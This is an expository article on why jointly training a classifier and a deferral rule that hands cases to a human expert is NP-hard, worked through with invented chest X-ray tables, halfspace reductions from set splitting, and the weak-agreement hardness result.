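# Why learning to defer to human experts is computationally harder than ordinary supervised learning

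## What does it mean to learn when to defer, and when is a learning problem called hard?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning on systems that decide some cases automatically and hand the others to a person. Such a system learns both a *classifier*, which predicts an answer, and a *deferral rule*, which determines for each case whether to use that prediction or let a human expert decide. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation as a current application, in which an algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

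Much of the research is about how to train the two parts to suit each other. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this joint training is computationally hard even when a perfect pair exists. "Hard" here is a precise term from complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Six X-rays

Mozannar and colleagues set up the problem with a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, where either a classifier or a radiologist decides each film. Each past film provides a training triple: the features *x*, which are numbers that describe the image; the human prediction *h*, which is one radiologist's conclusion; and the true label *y*, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The label may itself come from doctors, for example from the consensus of three or more radiologists, as long as the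 one who supplied *h* is not one of them.

The radiologist may also know things that the image does not show, which researchers call side information. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of the patient's medical records, which the human can open and the AI cannot. The training data contain the radiologist's conclusion on each film but not the side information behind it, so the system must learn which films she tends to get right without access to her reasons.

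The classifier *m* takes the features and returns 0 or 1. The deferral rule *r* takes the same features and returns 1 to hand the film to the radiologist or 0 to keep it for the classifier. (Many papers call *r* the rejector.) The system's answer is then (1 − *r*)*m* + *rh*, which equals *m* when *r* is 0 and *h* when *r* is 1. The system error is the probability that this answer is wrong:

$$L(m,r) = \Pr\big[(1-r(x))\,m(x) + r(x)\,h \neq y\big]$$

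This example uses six invented chest X-ray films, each scored from 0 to 10 for opacity (the amount of white haze in the lungs) and blur. The classifier reports pneumonia when opacity is at least 5. The deferral rule sends every film with blur of at least 5 to the human expert.

| Film | Opacity | Blur | Label *y* | Radiologist *h* | Classifier *m* | Deferral rule *r* | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
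| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, right |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, right |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, right |
| D | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, right |
| E | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, right |
| F | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, wrong |

The radiologist alone would misread B, C and F, an error of 3/6. The classifier alone would misread D and E, an error of 2/6. The system errs only on F, where its output is (1 − 1) × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 and the label is 0, so its error on these films is 1/6. The classifier's mistakes on D and E don't add to the system's error, because the classifier never decides those films. The deferral rule therefore determines which of the classifier's mistakes matter, but whether it was wise to defer a film depends on what the classifier would have predicted.

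### Deferring and abstaining

Classifiers that decline some cases are much older than learning to defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and rejections back to a 1970 paper by Chow. In that tradition, each rejection carries a fixed penalty *c*, and the best policy is to predict only when confidence is at least 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier abstains whenever its confidence falls below 80%. This rule does not depend on what happens to a case after the classifier rejects it.

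Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually has to decide the rejected cases, and that the choice of which cases to reject should take that person's strengths and weaknesses into account. They named this problem learning to defer. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Abstaining on those cases does not help if the doctor who receives them is even worse at it. They also proved that the older framework, abstention with a fixed penalty, is the special case of theirs in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

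Mozannar and Sontag worked out what an ideal deferral rule looks like when the aim is to minimise system error. It hands over a case exactly when the human's chance of being right, given the features, is at least as high as the probability of the likeliest label:

$$r^*(x) = 1 \quad\text{when}\quad \Pr[h = y \mid x] \;\ge\; \max_{k}\,\Pr[y = k \mid x]$$

If a film's features make pneumonia 70% likely, a classifier with a fixed penalty of 0.2 for abstaining will abstain, because its 30% chance of error exceeds the penalty. But if the radiologist reads films like this one correctly only 60% of the time, the ideal rule has the classifier make the prediction.

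The formula would solve the whole problem if we knew both probabilities for every possible film and could use functions of any shape. In practice, training starts from a finite set of triples and a limited family of functions. The idea of training a predictor and a rejection function jointly came from the abstention literature, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits it to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016. Mozannar and Sontag applied it to human experts, using samples of the expert's decisions and a surrogate loss, a smooth function that training minimises in place of the error count. They remarked in passing that the system error itself is computationally hard to minimise, and this was proved for one family of functions three years later.

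The set-up is still in use. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) minimises the same error over the same two functions, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) lists extensions to several experts and to several tasks at once.

### Halfspaces and linear programming

The 2023 proof uses a family of functions called halfspaces. A halfspace is a yes/no rule that checks which side of a flat boundary a point is on. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. Both rules in the table are halfspaces, each giving one feature a weight of zero.

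These rules are very simple, but Mozannar and colleagues give practical reasons for using them. Deferral data are expensive because every case needs a human prediction as well as a true label, and small models need less data. Practitioners also often take a large pretrained network and train only its last layer, which is linear, so the features can be a rich description of an image such as an X-ray.

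Another pair of rules does better on the six films than the pair in the table. Its classifier reports pneumonia when opacity minus blur is at least 3, and its deferral rule hands over only films with opacity of at most 1.5. The radiologist then receives only film D and reads it correctly, and the classifier is right about the other five, so the system error on the six films is zero. Data are *realizable* when some rule, or pair of rules, in the allowed class makes no error on them, and *noisy* when none does.

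Realizability depends on the class. No single halfspace, working without the radiologist, fits these six films. Films C and D show pneumonia and films B and E do not, but both pairs have the same midpoint, at opacity 4 and blur 5. A flat boundary that puts two films on one side also puts their midpoint there. To separate C and D from B and E, it would have to put the shared midpoint on both sides, which is impossible.

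When one halfspace does fit the data, a computer can find it quickly by linear programming, a standard method for choosing numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture notes, writes one inequality for each example. The unknowns are the two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an offset $w_0$, which does the job of the threshold. The sum has to be at least 0 for a film with pneumonia and at most −1 for a film without it. Films A, B and C give:

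$$\begin{aligned}
w_0 + 8w_1 + 1w_2 &\ge 0 &&\text{(A, pneumonia)}\\
w_0 + 2w_1 + 2w_2 &\le -1 &&\text{(B, none)}\\
w_0 + 7w_1 + 3w_2 &\ge 0 &&\text{(C, pneumonia)}
\end{aligned}$$

The choice $w_0 = -5$, $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ satisfies all three, with sums of 3, −3 and 2. This is the rule "opacity at least 5" from the table. The −1 stands in for "less than zero", because linear programs do not allow strict inequalities. Any negative number would work, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not move the boundary.

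When the other three films are added, the inequalities for C and D sum to $2w_0 + 8w_1 + 10w_2 \ge 0$, and those for B and E sum to $2w_0 + 8w_1 + 10w_2 \le -2$. No numbers satisfy both, which is the midpoint argument in algebraic form. A linear-programming algorithm either finds a solution or detects such a contradiction in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the input.

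### From the table to new patients

A pair that fits six films may fail on the seventh. The perfect pair above sends all films with very low opacity to the radiologist because of one example, which is too little evidence to trust it yet. Its *training error*, the share of mistakes on the data used to choose it, is zero, but a hospital cares about the error on new films.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, connects the two. In Kanade's definition, a learner receives two numbers, ε and δ, and random examples labelled by an unknown target rule from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new cases drawn from the same source. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 in 100 training runs on average should yield a rule that errs on no more than 5% of new films. The learner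 must do this for every target in the class and every distribution of cases. It is efficient if the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

For halfspaces, fitting the training data is enough, provided there are enough data. Kanade proves that any halfspace with zero training error meets the PAC requirement once the number of examples reaches a constant multiple of

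$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{d+1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *d* is the number of features. The quantity *d* + 1 is the VC dimension of halfspaces, the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. The demand for data therefore grows only in proportion to the number of features. Together with linear programming this yields an efficient learner for one halfspace, a result that Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, credit to a landmark 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues. It is the baseline against which to judge deferral.

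Conversely, an efficient learner is also an efficient method for fitting tables, so learning is hard if fitting tables is hard. Take any finite table with *N* rows and let a "new case" be a row drawn from it at random. One wrong row gives an error of 1/*N*, so a learner that achieves an error of 1/(2*N*) has fitted the table perfectly. Mozannar and colleagues use this link to turn the deferral problem into one about training error.

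### What "hard" means

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can *check* in polynomial time. Deciding whether a table of films has a perfect pair of halfspaces is in NP, because one pass through the films shows whether a proposed pair makes a mistake. Finding such a pair could take far longer. The P versus NP question is whether any problem in NP requires more than polynomial time. It remains open, though most researchers expect that the answer is yes.

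A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. The usual way to prove this is a *reduction*, a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one. *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning* (Blum, 2018) has a short reduction that also shows how noise affects the easy baseline.

The translation starts from an NP-hard graph problem, which can be pictured as choosing from a guest list. Some pairs of guests are enemies, and the host wants the largest group with no two enemies in it. The translation builds a table with one feature per guest. One row is all zeros and has label 0. Each guest gets a row with a 1 in that guest's column, zeros elsewhere, and label 1. Each pair of enemies gets a row with a 1 in both their columns, zeros elsewhere, and label 0.

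If a halfspace gets every label-0 row right, its threshold must be positive, because the row of zeros sums to zero and has to fall below it. If the halfspace also gets the single rows of two enemies right, each of their weights is at least the threshold. Their sum then exceeds the threshold, so the halfspace wrongly labels their joint row 1. The guests whose rows it labels correctly therefore include no two enemies. Conversely, for any group with no two enemies, a halfspace with weight 1 for members, −1 for everyone else and a threshold of 1/2 gets every label-0 row right and, among the guests' single rows, exactly the members' rows. Each label-0 row is copied more times than there are guests, so getting it wrong adds more errors than it could prevent on the guests' rows. The halfspace with the fewest errors therefore identifies the largest friendly group, and a fast way to find it would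 solve the host's problem.

Minimising the error of a single halfspace on noisy data is therefore already NP-hard, so a proof that pairs of halfspaces are hard on noisy data would have surprised few people. Mozannar and colleagues prove that pairs are hard even on realizable data, where learning a single halfspace is easy.

The theorem holds unless NP = RP, a condition that allows for learners that use randomness. RP is the class of yes/no questions for which some randomized polynomial-time algorithm always returns no when the true answer is no, and returns yes at least half the time when it is yes. Running the algorithm twenty times reduces the chance of missing a yes to less than one in a million. Researchers think NP = RP is about as unlikely as P = NP.

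The theorem also concerns *proper* learning, in which the output must belong to the same class as the target, here a pair of halfspaces. An *improper* learner may output any predictor that a computer can evaluate quickly, which sometimes removes the difficulty. For example, a diagnostic rule might have three alternatives, such as "fever and cough, or haze and low oxygen, or chills and chest pain". Kanade shows that no efficient proper learner exists for such rules unless RP = NP. But each rule is equivalent to a list of requirements that must all hold, where every requirement takes one condition from each alternative, such as "fever or haze or chills" and "fever or haze or chest pain". These lists are easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible requirement of three conditions and removes those that some positive example violates. The resulting list predicts as well as the original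 rule would, but has a different form. The blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* attributes this separation between proper and improper learning to Pitt and Valiant.

The hardness of a learning problem depends on how quickly the computation grows as the problem gets larger. There are 64 ways to divide six films between a radiologist and a classifier, and a laptop can try them all in an instant. A hundred films allow about 10³⁰ divisions, which would take some forty trillion years to try at a billion per second. But if the films have only two features, a straight line can split a hundred of them in fewer than 10,000 ways, and a computer can try each one. The number of possible splits becomes unmanageable when the number of features grows along with the number of films.

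A hardness theorem is also about the worst case. It rules out an algorithm that is fast on every dataset, including datasets constructed to be difficult. Mozannar and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution of the data beyond realizability, so their proof can use the most difficult datasets that satisfy it. The films in a particular hospital's archive may be much easier to learn from.

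## Why is training the classifier and the deferral rule together hard when each alone is easy?

If you know either the classifier or the deferral rule in a perfect pair of halfspaces, you can find the other quickly by linear programming, but finding both is hard when you know neither.

### Finding one half from the other

Suppose the hospital with the six films already has the perfect deferral rule, which sends films with opacity of at most 1.5 to the radiologist. She receives film D and reads it correctly. The classifier then has to be right about the other five films and may give any answer on D. This is the ordinary problem of fitting one halfspace to labelled data, with one inequality for each kept film. No halfspace satisfies the inequalities for all six films, but some satisfy the five that remain without D, including the rule "opacity minus blur at least 3".

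Now suppose the hospital has that classifier and lacks the deferral rule. The classifier is wrong only on D, and the radiologist is wrong on B, C and F. The deferral rule must therefore hand over D and keep B, C and F. Films A and E impose no condition, because the classifier and the radiologist both read them correctly. If the rule defers a film when $v_0 + v_1 \cdot \text{opacity} + v_2 \cdot \text{blur}$ is at least 0, the conditions are:

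$$\begin{aligned}
v_0 + 1v_1 + 7v_2 &\ge 0 &&\text{(D, defer)}\\
v_0 + 2v_1 + 2v_2 &\le -1 &&\text{(B, keep)}\\
v_0 + 7v_1 + 3v_2 &\le -1 &&\text{(C, keep)}\\
v_0 + 4v_1 + 9v_2 &\le -1 &&\text{(F, keep)}
\end{aligned}$$

The choice $v_0 = 3$, $v_1 = -2$, $v_2 = 0$ satisfies all four, with sums of 1, −1, −11 and −5. It is the rule "opacity at most 1.5" again.

Both steps work on any realizable dataset. The human and the perfect classifier are never both wrong about the same case, because one of them decides it and the pair makes no errors. The deferral rule must therefore choose whichever one is right, and can choose either when both are. A linear program can handle these constraints.

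### The credit assignment problem

In real training, neither the classifier nor the deferral rule is given in advance. The radiologist misread B, C and F, so any perfect pair keeps those films and classifies them correctly. She read A, D and E correctly, so a perfect pair can either defer each of these films or keep it and classify it correctly. As Mozannar and colleagues point out, neither option is penalized when the human is right, so the training data don't directly indicate which one to take.

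Theorists knew this ambiguity from an older problem, learning a rule that outputs 1 only when two halfspaces both output 1. If a case has label 0, at least one halfspace must output 0, but the label does not show which. Alman and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, citing a 1990 paper by Baum, and write that researchers have long blamed it for making such rules hard to learn.

If the human is right on *k* cases, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> ways to assign them to the human or the classifier. Any one assignment can be checked with two linear programs, one to find a deferral rule that produces it and one to find a classifier that fits the kept cases. In the six-film example, three cases are ambiguous, so there are eight assignments. Only deferring D alone allows a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors. In each of the other seven assignments, either the deferral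 rule or the classifier would have to separate one pair of films from another when the lines connecting each pair cross, which no straight boundary can do.

The number of assignments doubles with each additional ambiguous case, but having many candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. If the radiologist were right about every film, *k* would be as large as possible, yet deferring every film would solve the problem. If she were wrong about every film, *k* would be zero and solving one linear program would be enough.

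The difficulty also depends on the number of features. When that number is fixed, a computer can try every split, solving one linear program for the kept cases of each. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, proved more generally that for any fixed number of flat boundaries in any fixed dimension, deciding whether they can separate two sets of points takes polynomial time. He also proved that the problem is NP-complete even for two boundaries when the dimension can grow. (NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP.) A proof that deferral is hard therefore needs a reduction to show that no shortcut through the 2<sup>*k*</sup> assignments exists in general.

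### A dataset with three cases

The smallest example of the problem has three cases. Each has two features, measured relative to an average so they can be negative, and the human always answers 0. The deferral rule sends a case to the human when its first feature is negative. The classifier answers 1 when the second feature is positive.

| Case | Label | Human | Classifier | Deferral rule | System's answer |
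|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | keep | 1, right |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | defer | 0, right |
| (3, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep | 0, right |

Working alone, the human gets one of the three cases wrong, (1, 1). No single halfspace fits all three labels, because (1, 1) is the midpoint of the other two cases, which have the opposite label. The classifier and the deferral rule together make no errors. The classifier is wrong about (−1, 3), but the deferral rule sends that case to the human.

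The human is right on both (−1, 3) and (3, −1), so each can go to either the human or the classifier. Deferring both is impossible because the deferral boundary would have to separate them from their own midpoint. Deferring neither is impossible because the classifier's boundary would have to do the same. Exactly one of them must therefore be deferred, and either will do. The two cases are mirror images with the same label and the same human answer, so the decision to defer (−1, 3) can't be made from that case alone and depends on whether (3, −1) is deferred.

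Training the classifier first, on all the data, and the deferral rule afterwards can miss the best pair. The best single halfspace makes one error on these three cases, and it can make that error on any of them. If it errs on (−1, 3), some deferral rule can be combined with it to make no errors. A classifier that always answers 0 errs on (1, 1), where the human errs too, so no deferral rule can correct the mistake. Both classifiers have an error of 1/3 on their own. If (−1, 3) and (3, −1) each occur twice in the data, the classifier that always answers 0 is strictly the best by itself, with one error in five, while the classifier from the perfect pair makes two.

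*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* calls this order of training "staged learning". It proves that for every class of classifiers, some combination of data and expert makes the staged system's error exceed that of the best pair by at least 1/(*V* + 1), where *V* is the VC dimension of the class. Halfspaces with two features have a VC dimension of 3, so the extra error can be a quarter of all cases. The bound assumes that both stages find their exact optimum on unlimited data, so the extra error comes entirely from the order of training.

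### Turning intersections into deferral problems

The hardness proof by Mozannar and colleagues starts from the older problem of fitting data with an intersection of two halfspaces. The *intersection* of halfspaces $g_1$ and $g_2$ outputs 1 when both output 1, and 0 otherwise. With two features, the points where it outputs 1 usually form a wedge between two straight lines. The *exact agreement* problem is to find two halfspaces whose intersection perfectly fits a finite table of cases and labels, given that some such pair exists. The corresponding problem for deferral is to find a classifier and a deferral rule, both halfspaces, that together make no error on a table of cases, labels and human predictions.

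To turn an intersection table into a deferral table, add a column for the human prediction and fill it with zeros. Then match the functions as follows:

$$m = g_1, \qquad r = 1 - g_2, \qquad h = 0$$

The deferral rule is a halfspace because 1 − $g_2$ just swaps the two sides of $g_2$'s boundary. (If a case lies exactly on the boundary, a tiny shift puts it on the correct side without moving any other case in the table.) Substituting these into the formula for the system's answer gives

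$$(1-r)\,m + r\,h \;=\; g_2\,g_1 + (1-g_2)\cdot 0 \;=\; g_1 g_2,$$

which is 1 exactly when both halfspaces output 1. The system therefore gives the same answer as the intersection on every case.

Mozannar and colleagues verify the same fact through the errors. Write $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. On a table with *n* rows, the system error is

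$$\begin{aligned}
&\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x_i)=1]\;\mathbb{1}[h_i\neq y_i] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[r(x_i)=0]\;\mathbb{1}[m(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)\\
=\;&\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbb{1}[r(x_i)=1]\;\mathbb{1}[y_i=1] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[r(x_i)=0]\;\mathbb{1}[m(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)\\
=\;&\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\mathbb{1}[g_2(x_i)=0]\;\mathbb{1}[y_i=1] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[g_2(x_i)=1]\;\mathbb{1}[g_1(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)
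\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the definition, which counts deferred cases when the human is wrong and kept cases when the classifier is wrong. The middle line uses *h* = 0, since a human who always answers 0 is wrong exactly when the label is 1. The bottom line replaces *r* and *m* with the two halfspaces.

The result is also the error of the intersection. Where $g_2$ is 0, the intersection outputs 0 and errs if the label is 1. Where $g_2$ is 1, the intersection equals $g_1$, so it errs whenever $g_1$ does.

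A fast algorithm for deferral would now let us solve the intersection problem. We would add the column of zeros, run the algorithm to get *m* and *r*, and return $g_1 = m$ and $g_2 = 1 - r$. If some intersection fits the original table, a perfect pair exists for the deferral table, so the algorithm's guarantee applies. The equality of errors also holds for imperfect pairs, so Mozannar and colleagues can reuse the translation with a theorem by Khot and Saket about targets much weaker than zero error.

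The three-case dataset is an example of this translation. Its label is 1 only where the first feature is at least 0 and the second is positive, and its human always answers 0. Such an expert is unrealistic, like a radiologist who never reports pneumonia, but an algorithm that works for every expert has to work for this one. The reduction doesn't rule out faster algorithms for more realistic experts.

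### Why intersections are hard

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a small network in which two halfspaces feed their outputs into a third. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples. Their proof centers on the case where the third node outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the intersection problem.

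The hardness proof reduces from set splitting, which Lovász had proved NP-complete. An example of set splitting is a school dividing its pupils between two buses, given a list of groups that must not ride entirely on one bus. The groups may overlap. This is easy with a few pupils, but no known method works quickly for every long list.

The reduction builds a table with one feature per pupil:

- A row of zeros has label 1.
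- Each pupil gets a row with a 1 in that pupil's column and zeros elsewhere, and its label is 0.
- Each gang gets a row with a 1 in the column of every member and zeros elsewhere, and its label is 1.

If a valid division of the *n* pupils exists, we can build one halfspace for each bus. Each halfspace gives weight −1 to the pupils on its bus and weight *n* to everyone else, and outputs 1 when the sum is at least −1/2. The row of zeros sums to 0 and passes both halfspaces. The row of a single pupil sums to −1 in the halfspace for that pupil's bus, so the intersection outputs 0. For each bus, every gang has at least one member who is not on it and adds *n* to the sum, while the other members can subtract at most *n* − 1. The gang's row therefore passes both halfspaces, so the intersection labels every row correctly.

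Conversely, suppose two halfspaces have an intersection that fits the table. Every pupil's row has label 0, so it fails at least one of them. Put the pupil on bus 1 if the row fails $g_1$, and on bus 2 otherwise. Now suppose a whole gang were on bus 1. The row of zeros passes $g_1$, so its threshold *t* is at most 0. Each gang member's row fails $g_1$, so each member's weight is below *t*. Because *t* is zero or negative, the sum of these weights is also below *t*. The gang's own row would then fail $g_1$, which contradicts its label of 1. The same argument works for bus 2. So the table has a perfect intersection exactly when the school has a valid division.

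Blum and Rivest illustrate the construction with three elements and two subsets, here pupils 1, 2 and 3 and the gangs {1, 2} and {2, 3}. One valid division puts pupil 2 on bus 1 and the other two on bus 2. Its halfspaces have weights (3, −1, 3) for $g_1$ and (−1, 3, −1) for $g_2$. Adding a human who always answers 0 turns the table into a deferral problem:

| Row | Features | Label | Sum in $g_1$ | Classifier *m* | Sum in $g_2$ | Who decides | System's answer |
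|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | classifier | 1 |
| Pupil 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | human | 0 |
| Pupil 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 | classifier | 0 |
| Pupil 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | human | 0 |
| Gang {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | classifier | 1 |
| Gang {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | classifier | 1 |

The human is right only on the three pupil rows, so those are the ambiguous cases. The system defers the pupils on bus 2 and keeps the pupil on bus 1. In this example, deciding which ambiguous cases to defer is the same task as assigning pupils to buses, and the gangs' rows rule out most of the assignments.

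For their full theorem, Blum and Rivest add three more features and six more rows to prevent the network's third node from combining its inputs in some other way. The deferral proof doesn't need these additions. Megiddo had reached the same conclusion about two boundaries with a different proof, but that proof doesn't work when every feature must be 0 or 1. The set-splitting table contains only zeros and ones, so exact agreement for deferral is hard even when each feature is the answer to a yes/no question.

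### From exact agreement to learning

The set-splitting reduction concerns the yes/no question of whether a perfect intersection exists. In exact agreement, a perfect pair is guaranteed to exist and the task is to find it, but the guarantee does not make the problem easier. If an algorithm always found a perfect pair within, say, *n*<sup>3</sup> steps when one exists, we could answer the yes/no question for any table by running the algorithm for *n*<sup>3</sup> steps and checking its output. If it has produced a pair that makes no error, the answer is yes. If the pair makes an error or the algorithm has not finished, the answer is no. So a polynomial-time algorithm for exact agreement would imply P = NP, which is how Mozannar and colleagues state their result.

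An efficient proper PAC learner could also solve exact agreement, since we can use any efficient learner to fit finite tables. Mozannar and colleagues require the learner to find a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule with probability at least 99%.

Because the learner sees a random sample, it may fail to find a perfect pair even when one exists. Checking its pair against the table catches any mistake, so the algorithm never answers yes wrongly. RP allows this one-sided error, so an efficient proper learner for realizable deferral with halfspaces would put an NP-complete problem in RP, which would imply NP = RP.

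The argument applies only to proper learning, where the learner must output a pair of halfspaces. Any such pair that fits the set-splitting table gives a valid division of the pupils. A predictor of another form could fit every row just by storing the table, which would not solve the school's problem.

Joint training on noisy data is hard even without the credit assignment problem. For this case, Mozannar and colleagues use a human who is wrong about every row. Deferring then never helps, so there is no ambiguity about which rows to defer. The remaining problem is fitting a single halfspace to noisy labels, which is already hard.

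### Why alternating between the halves can get stuck

Since each half is easy given the other, an obvious method is to alternate between fitting the classifier with the deferral rule fixed and fitting the deferral rule with the classifier fixed. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) developed a method of this type in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. It first trains the model on all cases, with no deferral. In each later round, it compares the model's loss with the human's on every training case, gives the human the cases where the model's loss exceeds the human's by the most, up to a set limit, and retrains the model on the rest. Only at the end does it train a separate deferral rule, which has to work on new cases without their labels.

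Okati and colleagues also explain why retraining helps. When a model is optimal for the full dataset, the parameter changes that would reduce the loss on individual cases cancel out. Once the deferred cases are removed, the changes usually no longer cancel, and a different model does better on the remaining cases. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, every round improves the system and the procedure converges to a local minimum of the training loss, a point that small changes cannot improve.

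A local minimum can still be far from the best pair of classifier and deferral rule. Suppose the method counts errors on a dataset of five rows, in which (1, 1) occurs once and (−1, 3) and (3, −1) occur twice each. The best classifier for all five rows always answers 0. This classifier and the human are both wrong on (1, 1) and right on the other rows. Since the human never does better than the classifier, the method defers nothing and trains the same classifier again. Its error stays at 1/5, although a perfect pair exists. To reach that pair, the method would have to defer (−1, 3) before doing so brings any benefit. The next classifier would then not need to fit (−1, 3) and could get (1, 1) right.

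In practice the method minimises a smooth loss, which can break ties like these but does not in general remove local minima. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters and its curvature stays between $\Lambda_{\min}$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$, Okati and colleagues prove that the final loss exceeds the best possible by at most

$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-b)^2},$$

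where *H* limits how fast the loss can change and *b* is the largest share of cases that the human may receive. This is compatible with the hardness theorem. The bound is a fixed number that further rounds do not reduce, and it concerns the smooth loss, not the number of errors.

Mozannar and colleagues ran the method on synthetic data built so that a perfect or nearly perfect pair of halfspaces existed. It reached a test accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 97.9% for their own loss function. Some of the gap may be because the method was meant for experts whose answer probabilities are available, and here it had only single answers.

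An older experiment on intersections was more encouraging. In *Bilinear Separation of Two Sets in n-Space*, Bennett and Mangasarian (1993) measured how far each of the two halfspaces was from excluding a label-0 point, and multiplied the two numbers to get the point's penalty. The penalty is zero if either halfspace excludes the point, so the method does not have to decide in advance which one should. With one halfspace fixed, minimizing the total penalty over the other becomes a linear program. They proved that alternating between the two halfspaces stops after finitely many steps, either at a perfect solution or at a point that meets a necessary condition for one but may not be one.

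Bennett and Mangasarian's early runs often stopped at such useless points, where one halfspace had only zero weights or both halfspaces were identical. In deferral terms, two identical halfspaces are a classifier that answers 1 on every case it keeps. They then chose better starting points and added a constraint that excluded zero weights. After that, their algorithms solved all 140 random test problems, 90 of which were intersection problems with up to 100 features and 1,000 points. They generated these problems by drawing two random planes and scattering points at random over a sphere, so the data contained nothing like the overlapping groups in a set-splitting table.

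## Why can even a small improvement be out of reach?

Exact agreement is computationally hard, but a hospital doesn't need a system that never errs. A pair that gets 2% of films wrong would do nearly as well as a perfect one. Blum and Rivest's table of pupils and gangs doesn't rule out finding such a pair quickly, because the table has an easy solution that is almost perfect. The deferral rule keeps every row, and the classifier answers 1 whenever at least two features are 1. It correctly answers 0 on each pupil's row, which contains a single 1, and 1 on each gang's row, which contains at least two. Its only mistake is on the row of zeros, so with 500 pupils and 499 gangs it makes one error in a thousand rows.

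Mozannar and colleagues therefore prove a much stronger theorem, in which the target is barely better than guessing.

### Weak agreement

In the *weak agreement* problem, the input is again a finite table of cases, labels and human predictions on which some pair of halfspaces makes no errors. The task is to find a pair with a system error of at most 1/2 − γ, for a fixed γ > 0. With γ = 0.01, a pair that gets 49% of the cases wrong is good enough.

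Achieving an error of one half requires no learning. The deferral rule can keep every case for the classifier, which can always give the more common label and be right at least half the time. Weak agreement requires an error slightly below one half.

The theorem states that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a pair of halfspaces with error at most 1/2 − ε for any constant ε > 0, however small, even when a perfect pair exists. Every fast algorithm therefore fails on some tables that a perfect pair would fit, and its pair does hardly better on them than a constant answer. For a single halfspace, linear programming finds a perfect fit whenever one exists. Adding a second halfspace and a human raises the best error that a fast algorithm can guarantee in the perfect-fit case from zero to about one half.

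Ruling out even a 49% error matters because a weak learner, one that does only slightly better than one half, can be used to build an accurate predictor. A technique called boosting trains the weak learner many times, each time giving more weight to the cases that earlier rounds got wrong, and then lets the resulting predictors vote. If the learner beats one half by a fixed margin under every weighting, the vote can become as accurate as we like. For deferral, the vote would combine many classifier-and-rule pairs instead of producing a single pair, but it might serve a hospital just as well. The theorem rules out the weak learner that boosting usually starts from.

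### All of the points, or barely half

The strength of Theorem 1 comes from a result in *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces* (Khot and Saket, 2008). In this report, a table is *solvable* if some intersection of two halfspaces labels every point correctly, and *hopeless* if no function of up to ℓ halfspaces labels more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of the points correctly. Khot and Saket prove that, for any fixed ℓ and ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell solvable tables from hopeless ones unless NP = RP.

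A function of ℓ halfspaces is any rule that depends on a point only through ℓ yes/no answers, each from one halfspace. A majority vote among nine halfspaces is an example with ℓ = 9. Khot and Saket first stated their result for intersections, but their proof covers every such function. This generality matters for deferral because a designer might try to escape the theorem by giving the algorithm a little more freedom. If the human always answers 0, a system with one deferral rule and eight specialised classifiers is still a function of nine halfspaces, so the extra classifiers don't help on a hopeless table.

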